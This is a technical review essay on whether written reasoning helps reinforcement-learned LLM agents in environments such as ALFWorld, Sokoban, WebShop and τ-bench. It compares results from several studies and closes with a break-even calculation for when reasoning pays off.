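The table shows peak success for Qwen2.5-3B in four environments. MetaMathQA consists of mathematics questions, and in Countdown the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number.

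| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 67.0 | 92.6 | 97.9 |
| PPO with filter | 28.9 | 77.9 | 93.2 | 97.9 |
| GRPO | 12.1 | 70.9 | 91.2 | 95.7 |
| GRPO with filter | 21.1 | 67.9 | 92.4 | 97.9 |

The average gain was 6.9 points with PPO and 2.4 with GRPO (the paper reports 3.7 for GRPO, which doesn't match the four GRPO scores it lists). Across the models and algorithms in the main comparison, the filter raised 30 of 40 scores, lowered eight and left two unchanged. It also shortened each training step by 26 to 41% in one Sokoban test, because the model trained on fewer attempts.

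The main experiments in *RAGEN-2* all test agents in the environment where they trained, so the benefit they show is in-domain. It remains unknown whether an agent whose reasoning responds more to Sokoban puzzles would also do better at a shopping task. The filter could even increase specialisation by making training in one environment more effective.

### Changing the reasoning to see if the action changes

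A causal test changes the written reasoning while keeping the situation and the model fixed. Removing the reasoning shows whether the agent needs it, and cutting it short shows how much the agent needs before settling on an action. Replacing it with an argument for another action shows whether the text can change the agent's choice. Swapping in reasoning from another situation shows whether the specific content matters.

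Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used removal and replacement on Qwen3-8B in *Agentic Critical Training*. They first trained the model with GRPO to choose between two actions in ALFWorld, one from an expert and one sampled from the untrained model. The model reasoned before choosing, and its reward depended mainly on whether it picked the expert's action.

The team then tested the original and trained models on 400 new pairs of actions. In one condition, they closed the reasoning section before the model could write anything in it. In another, they inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action as though the model had written it.

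| Result (%) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice with its own reasoning | 45.00 | 86.50 |
| Correct choice without reasoning | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Correct choice after the wrong argument | 2.25 | 50.75 |
| Followed the wrong argument | 81.75 | 28.25 |

Removing the original model's reasoning made almost no difference, so that reasoning did not help it choose well. But the text could still strongly affect its choice, which a removal test alone would not have shown, because the model followed the inserted argument in over 80% of cases.

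Removing the reasoning lowered the trained model's accuracy by 5.75 points, or 23 pairs out of 400. The reasoning was therefore useful, but the model could make most of the right choices without it. The model was also much less likely to follow the wrong argument. Liu, Wang and colleagues likewise found that training makes agents less likely to change their action in response to reasoning.

Ignoring a wrong argument helps when the agent's direct choice is good. In a new environment, its direct choice may be bad and its reasoning right, but the experiment did not include such cases. The model also chose between only two options, in the environment where it had trained, whereas an agent acting freely has to produce its own command on every turn.

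The team also repeated the first stage of training without reasoning, then gave both versions the same imitation training and reinforcement learning. The version trained with reasoning did better in WebShop (42.8% against 38.5%) and ScienceWorld (34.6 points against 28.1). In ALFWorld, it did slightly better in familiar rooms and slightly worse in unseen ones. Practice in reasoning can therefore help an agent even when it can make most of its choices without reasoning, although these tests again used the training environments.

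### Idle reasoning and the three explanations

Liu, Guan and colleagues did not test whether their agents' actions depended on their reasoning. If the reasoning had no effect on the actions throughout training, reward must have improved the direct link from situation to action, both with and without reasoning. Agents that reasoned could then have learned brittle heuristics as easily as those that did not. The LLaVA agent that kept appending 10 shows that a fixed rule can control the action while the agent also states it in words.

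Idle reasoning would also undermine the skills explanation, since writing down a procedure can't raise success if the agent doesn't follow it. But a test in the training environment at the end of training could mislead, because reasoning that has become idle there may still guide the agent in a new environment. To find out, experimenters would need to take an agent trained in ALFWorld and replace its reasoning in both ALFWorld and WebShop.

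If the agent's actions did not depend on its written reasoning, forgetting could still explain the gap between the two modes, but the shielding hypothesis could not, because it requires the agent to change its behaviour by changing what it writes.

Writing out reasoning might still protect other abilities by keeping the agent in practice at writing more than fixed commands. In *Agentic Critical Training*, training Qwen3-8B to imitate expert actions in ALFWorld lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 51.5% to 44.6%. Further reinforcement learning in ALFWorld raised it to 52.4%, although neither stage included science questions. The imitation training had apparently made the model's knowledge harder to use without destroying it. The experiment does not show whether practice in reasoning caused the recovery.

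Idle text could also reduce forgetting through its length. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *RAGEN*, average the update over all the tokens in an attempt. In the earlier example with 800 tokens of reasoning and 60 of action, each action token would have a weight of 1/860 with reasoning on and 1/60 with it off. Reasoning would therefore make the direct training of actions about 14 times weaker, even if it were useless. This effect might be small, because the reasoning tokens also change the shared weights and common training software rescales small updates. If the effect does matter, meaningless text of the same length should protect the agent's other abilities about as well as real reasoning does.

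## When acting without reasoning is the better choice

Reasoning that doesn't affect an agent's actions only wastes tokens, but in some tasks agents succeed less often when they reason. Most of the evidence comes from customer service, and the evidence from images, robots and search queries is less direct.

### Agents that talk to customers

An ALFWorld agent knows its whole task from the start, whereas a customer-service agent has to find out what the customer wants and explain what is possible. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps with such work in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders or bookings with software tools, and 224 phone-assistant tasks, scored by how closely the agent's actions match a list of milestones.

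The team prompted seven models without training them and added reasoning in two ways. Six models had to call a "think" function before every reply or tool call. In a separate text-based set-up, all seven wrote a thought before each action, as in ReAct. The table shows the paper's reported changes in success, in points.

| Model | Think function, retail | Think function, airline | ReAct, retail | ReAct, airline |
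|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2.0 | −8.0 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | −6.0 | +0.9 | +4.1 |
| GPT-4o | −6.2 | −2.0 | −0.3 | −4.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −37.0 | −38.0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −6.7 | +3.8 | −3.9 | +4.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.1 | −14.0 | −6.1 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | – | −31.8 | +6.0 |

The think function lowered 17 of 18 scores, including those for the phone tasks. Several of these losses were small. Four of the six phone scores fell by less than 0.6 points, and GPT-5's 8-point loss in the airline tasks is a difference of only four tasks.

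The paper describes a similar trend for ReAct, but its scores don't show one, since seven rose, five fell and two stayed the same. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 38 points on the airline tasks with the think function and none with ReAct, so the compulsory function call may have done more harm than the reasoning. The model also normally reasons privately before it answers, so the version "without thinking" may have been reasoning already.

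Li and colleagues think reasoning makes agents "introverted", meaning that they tell the customer less. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order, but the shop can only cancel whole orders. The agent without reasoning explains this, and the customer decides to keep the order. The agent with reasoning just asks for confirmation, the customer agrees, and the task fails. The team picked examples in which only the agent with reasoning failed, so they don't show how common the problem is.

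Most models wrote shorter replies with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 1.24 replies of at least 150 tokens per task without reasoning and 0.40 with it. But shorter replies can't fully explain the worse performance, because GPT-5 and Gemini also did worse with the think function even though their averages barely changed (from 3.09 to 3.04 for GPT-5 and from 0.42 to 0.34 for Gemini).

The team also used GPT-4.1 to count the pieces of information that agents gave customers, and found that nearly all models gave fewer when reasoning. A person checked 20 DeepSeek conversations and counted 47.1 pieces per conversation without reasoning and 37.8 with it. GPT-4.1 counted 47.8 and 32.5, a larger drop.

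As a remedy, the team told agents to disclose as much information as possible. This raised five of six scores by 1.7 to 4 points and left the sixth unchanged. They tried the instruction only on agents without the think function, so the result shows that giving customers more information can help, but not that it would undo the harm from reasoning.

These results concern reasoning at test time, so they don't show what an agent would learn from reinforcement learning. An agent trained with simulated customers could learn to reason about what to tell them, because it would sometimes miss the reward if it left out a warning. ALFWorld has nobody to inform, so training there wouldn't teach an agent to do this.

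### Images, robots and search queries

If an agent can see what to do, or has done it many times, it may have nothing to work out. *Think or Not?* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, with and without reasoning on AITZ, a set of Android phone tasks. The model got 52.1% of the answers right either way and another 14.5% right only without reasoning. Whether reasoning helped overall also depends on how many answers were right only with it.

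Reasoning can still help agents that work from images. The VAGEN agents of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, which also take images as input, did much better when trained with reasoning. Their tasks included Sokoban and navigation, which require more than recognising what is in the picture.

Robot control may be another counterexample. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) describes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning for such models. Under unfamiliar conditions, the models trained with reinforcement learning executed movements much better and understood instructions moderately better, but the two methods did about equally well when the visual conditions changed.

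Reinforcement learning without written reasoning can therefore produce a policy that generalises, not just brittle heuristics. But the study compares training methods, not policies with and without reasoning. Its tests also seem closer to ALFWorld games in unseen rooms than to a move from ALFWorld to WebShop, because the robot still has to handle objects. Robots that can manage without written reasoning may still do better with it, as the real robot arm of Chen, Belkhale and colleagues did.

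*TongSearch-QR* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to rewrite search queries, and found that adding a separate reasoning section before the query did not improve the results. The paper suggests that such a section helps more in mathematics and programming, where answers must follow a specific format. A query can itself contain reasoning, for example by spelling out what a useful document would discuss. The result may therefore apply to WebShop searches, but probably not to ALFWorld, where household commands have no room for reasoning.

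### Training an agent to decide when to plan

An agent can reason on some turns and act directly on others. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained agents to decide when to write a plan. The plan stays in the prompt until the agent replaces it, so it can guide many later actions. Liu and colleagues' agents could not reread their earlier reasoning in this way.

Let *c* be everything the agent has seen, *p* its current plan and *p′* a new one. If V is the reward the agent can expect from then on, writing a new plan is worthwhile when

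E[V(c, p′) − V(c, p)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Writing a new plan is worthwhile when the expected improvement outweighs the tokens it uses, the time it takes to write, and the harm from changing plans too often. The agent doesn't calculate any of these values. It learns from the reward when to plan, and the team training it can subtract a penalty from that reward for each plan token.

The team first tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, without further training, in Crafter, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The model earned a reward of 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step took about 38,800 tokens, more than three times as many as planning every four steps. In a second game, a search through a partly hidden network, the agent that always planned turned back most often,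 which fits the idea that constant replanning makes an agent switch plans too often.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model V1 and V2 came from, in Crafter. Some agents went straight to reinforcement learning with PPO. Others first imitated 1,024 games played by the 70-billion-parameter model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. For the agent that never planned, the team removed the plans from these games but kept the actions.

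| Training | When the agent plans | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Reinforcement learning only | when it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | when it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Letting the agent plan improved its performance if it had first seen good examples and worsened it otherwise. So whether reasoning helps in reinforcement learning may depend on how well the initial policy already reasons. This could partly explain why the in-domain results of Liu and colleagues varied between V1 and V2.

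During the imitation stage, the version with plans also drifted less from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Paglieri and colleagues take this as a sign that plans prevent catastrophic forgetting. The result partly supports the shielding hypothesis, but it comes from supervised finetuning, and the measurement may not separate actions from plan text. They also trained agents only in Crafter and did not test whether those that planned kept more of their abilities in other environments.

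The trained agent's actions did depend on its plans to some extent, because it could follow plans written by people. With those plans, it collected diamonds and so completed the game, which it never did on its own. Yet when the team penalised the agent for plan tokens, it planned less often and more briefly, with little change in its score. The team suggests that the agent had learned to do much of its planning without writing it down. It may have needed written plans less as Crafter became familiar, as happened with the agents of Liu, Wang and colleagues.

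Getting an agent to plan selectively takes some care. Paglieri and colleagues found that prompts such as "plan only when necessary" tended to make models plan always or never. In early training runs, penalties for frequent planning and other faults often made agents stop planning altogether. *Think or Not?* found that its model kept reasoning when told to skip it on easy questions, and used supervised finetuning to teach the model that it could leave reasoning out.

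When an agent can choose whether to reason, it isn't fair to compare its success on tasks where it reasoned with its success on the rest. *Learning When to Think* (2025) trained question-answering models to adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of the question. In one test, accuracy was 90.1% on the questions a model answered without reasoning and 56.4% on those it reasoned about. The model tended to reason about the harder questions, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning hurt.

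None of these experiments tests agents under time pressure. Crafter pauses while the agent writes, so Paglieri and colleagues treat writing as taking no time. A robot arm catching a falling object would not have time to write a plan first.

### Written skills in place of reasoning

Much of an agent's reasoning is the same in every task. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) tried to do this reasoning once and save the result. They recorded attempts at 35 to 50 training tasks in each environment and gave the recordings to a coding agent, Claude Code, which looked for common mistakes and wrote a "skill" of 40 to 130 lines of practical rules. They then added these rules to the prompt of a model with reasoning off, without changing its weights.

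In one ALFWorld task, GPT-5.4-mini had to "put a cool tomato in microwave". Without reasoning or a skill, it put the tomato in the microwave without cooling it, then used the "look" command twenty times in a row until it ran out of steps. The skill contained a rule that words such as "cool" call for an action, and another for breaking out of repeated commands. With these rules, the model cooled the tomato in the fridge and finished the task. Across the ALFWorld tests, the share of tasks requiring heating, cooling or cleaning in which the model skipped that step fell from 35.9% to 11.5%.

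The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved, with output tokens per task in brackets. Telecom and retail are customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

| Model and environment | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 71.3 (3,723) | 56.7 (952) | 78.7 (832) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 61.3 (3,291) | 44.7 (960) | 56.0 (831) |
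| GPT-5.4-mini, telecom | 45.0 (2,143) | 19.2 (421) | 33.3 (597) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 35.0 (1,615) | 32.5 (536) | 40.8 (565) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, ALFWorld | 77.3 (9,232) | 82.7 (991) | 98.0 (619) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, spreadsheets | 56.0 (2,826) | 64.0 (2,432) | 67.3 (2,729) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, telecom | 93.3 (6,058) | 88.3 (985) | 93.3 (1,026) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, retail | 63.3 (4,124) | 60.0 (1,058) | 55.8 (1,180) |

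With reasoning off, adding the skill improved performance in seven of eight cases, and it matched or beat reasoning in five. In ALFWorld, Qwen did better with a skill than with reasoning while writing about a fifteenth as many tokens. Reasoning was still clearly better for GPT-5.4-mini in telecom and spreadsheets, where Singh and colleagues think each task has complications that no general rule could cover.

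Small differences in this table are unreliable. The team used only 40 or 50 test tasks per environment, ran them three times, and produced each skill only once. A second GPT-5.4-mini skill for spreadsheets, based on attempts both with and without reasoning, scored 46.0%, ten points below the first. The extra reasoning text may have misled the coding agent, but chance differences between skills could also explain the gap.

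An agent with a skill σ draws its action from π(a | s, σ). The skill replaces the reasoning *z* but stays the same in every situation within an environment. Text that doesn't depend on the situation can therefore be useful if it contains the right rules.

A skill also lets an agent specialise without forgetting. The ALFWorld rules about fridges and sinks would be useless in WebShop, but a developer can remove them and get the original model back. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so its side effects are much harder to undo. In a new environment, the agent would have to rely on its original abilities, possibly with reasoning on. Singh and colleagues tested each skill only on new tasks from the same environment.

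Each skill cost between $1.28 and $2.44 to write, not counting the recorded attempts. In telecom, GPT-5.4-mini used 1,546 fewer output tokens per task with the skill than with reasoning. At a hypothetical price of $4 per million output tokens, that would save about 0.6 cents per task, so a $2.44 skill would pay for itself after roughly 400 tasks. However, the success rate would also be 11.7 points lower, which could easily matter more than the token savings.

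When tokens are limited, acting directly can be the better choice even without a skill. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini could make two attempts with reasoning off for about 1,900 tokens, half as many as one attempt with reasoning on. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 81% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the single attempt with reasoning. The actual advantage would be smaller, because a model that misinterprets "cool tomato" once will probably do so again. The agent would also need a way to restart the task.

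### How many unfamiliar tasks make reasoning worthwhile?

Suppose a developer has to choose between an agent that trains and works with reasoning on and one that does both with reasoning off. Let *q* be the share of the agent's future tasks that come from unfamiliar environments. Let L be the in-domain success lost by keeping reasoning on, and G the mean cross-domain success gained. Keeping it on changes the overall success rate by

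q · G − (1 − q) · L

This is positive when

q > L / (L + G)

The scores of Liu and colleagues give these values:

| Run | L (points) | G (points) | Reasoning pays when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 trained in ALFWorld | 4.0 | 10.45 | 28% |
| V2 trained in Sokoban | 25.0 | 8.07 | 76% |
| V1 trained in WebShop | 4.0 | −1.2 | never |

When V1 was trained in ALFWorld, reasoning lowered in-domain success from 77.0% to 73.0%, so L is 4.0 points. It raised success by 14.4 points in WebShop and 6.5 in Sokoban, so G, the mean gain, is 10.45 points. The break-even share of cross-domain tasks is therefore 4.0 / 14.45, or about 28%. In the other four runs, reasoning improved both in-domain success and mean cross-domain success, so it is the better choice for any mix of tasks.

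The calculation assumes that every task is equally valuable. If each success in an unfamiliar environment were worth three times as much as one in Sokoban, the break-even share for V2 trained in Sokoban would fall from 76% to 51%. The calculation also gives no weight to the extra tokens. If they are counted as a loss of *k* points of success, the condition becomes q > (L + k) / (L + G). With *k* at 2 points, the break-even share for V1 trained in ALFWorld rises from 28% to 42%.

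The threshold is also only representative if the few environments tested are typical of the unfamiliar environments the agent might meet. For V1 trained in ALFWorld, the threshold would be 22% if all the unfamiliar tasks were like WebShop and 38% if they were all like Sokoban. The original 28% becomes 33% if it is calculated with the lower WebShop score of 10.8 that appears elsewhere in the paper. L is based on only a few test games, so the threshold could also be much lower or higher by chance.

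A developer who can tell which environment a task comes from may not have to make this choice. They could use the V1 agent trained in ALFWorld without reasoning for household tasks and the original V1 for everything else. The original V1 averaged 23.5% in WebShop and Sokoban, compared with 14.6% after ALFWorld training with reasoning and 4.2% after ALFWorld training without it. This combination would therefore beat either trained agent on any mix of familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

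The same approach would work for V2 and Sokoban, where the initial policy averaged 26.1% in the other three environments and the agent trained with reasoning enabled averaged 22.3%. It requires two sets of weights and a reliable way to sort the tasks. Sorting is easy when one environment describes furniture and the other lists products, but harder when the unfamiliar task is also set in a house and only the rules differ. The original model must also be reasonably good at the unfamiliar tasks. V1, for example, could shop only because it had already practised in WebShop.
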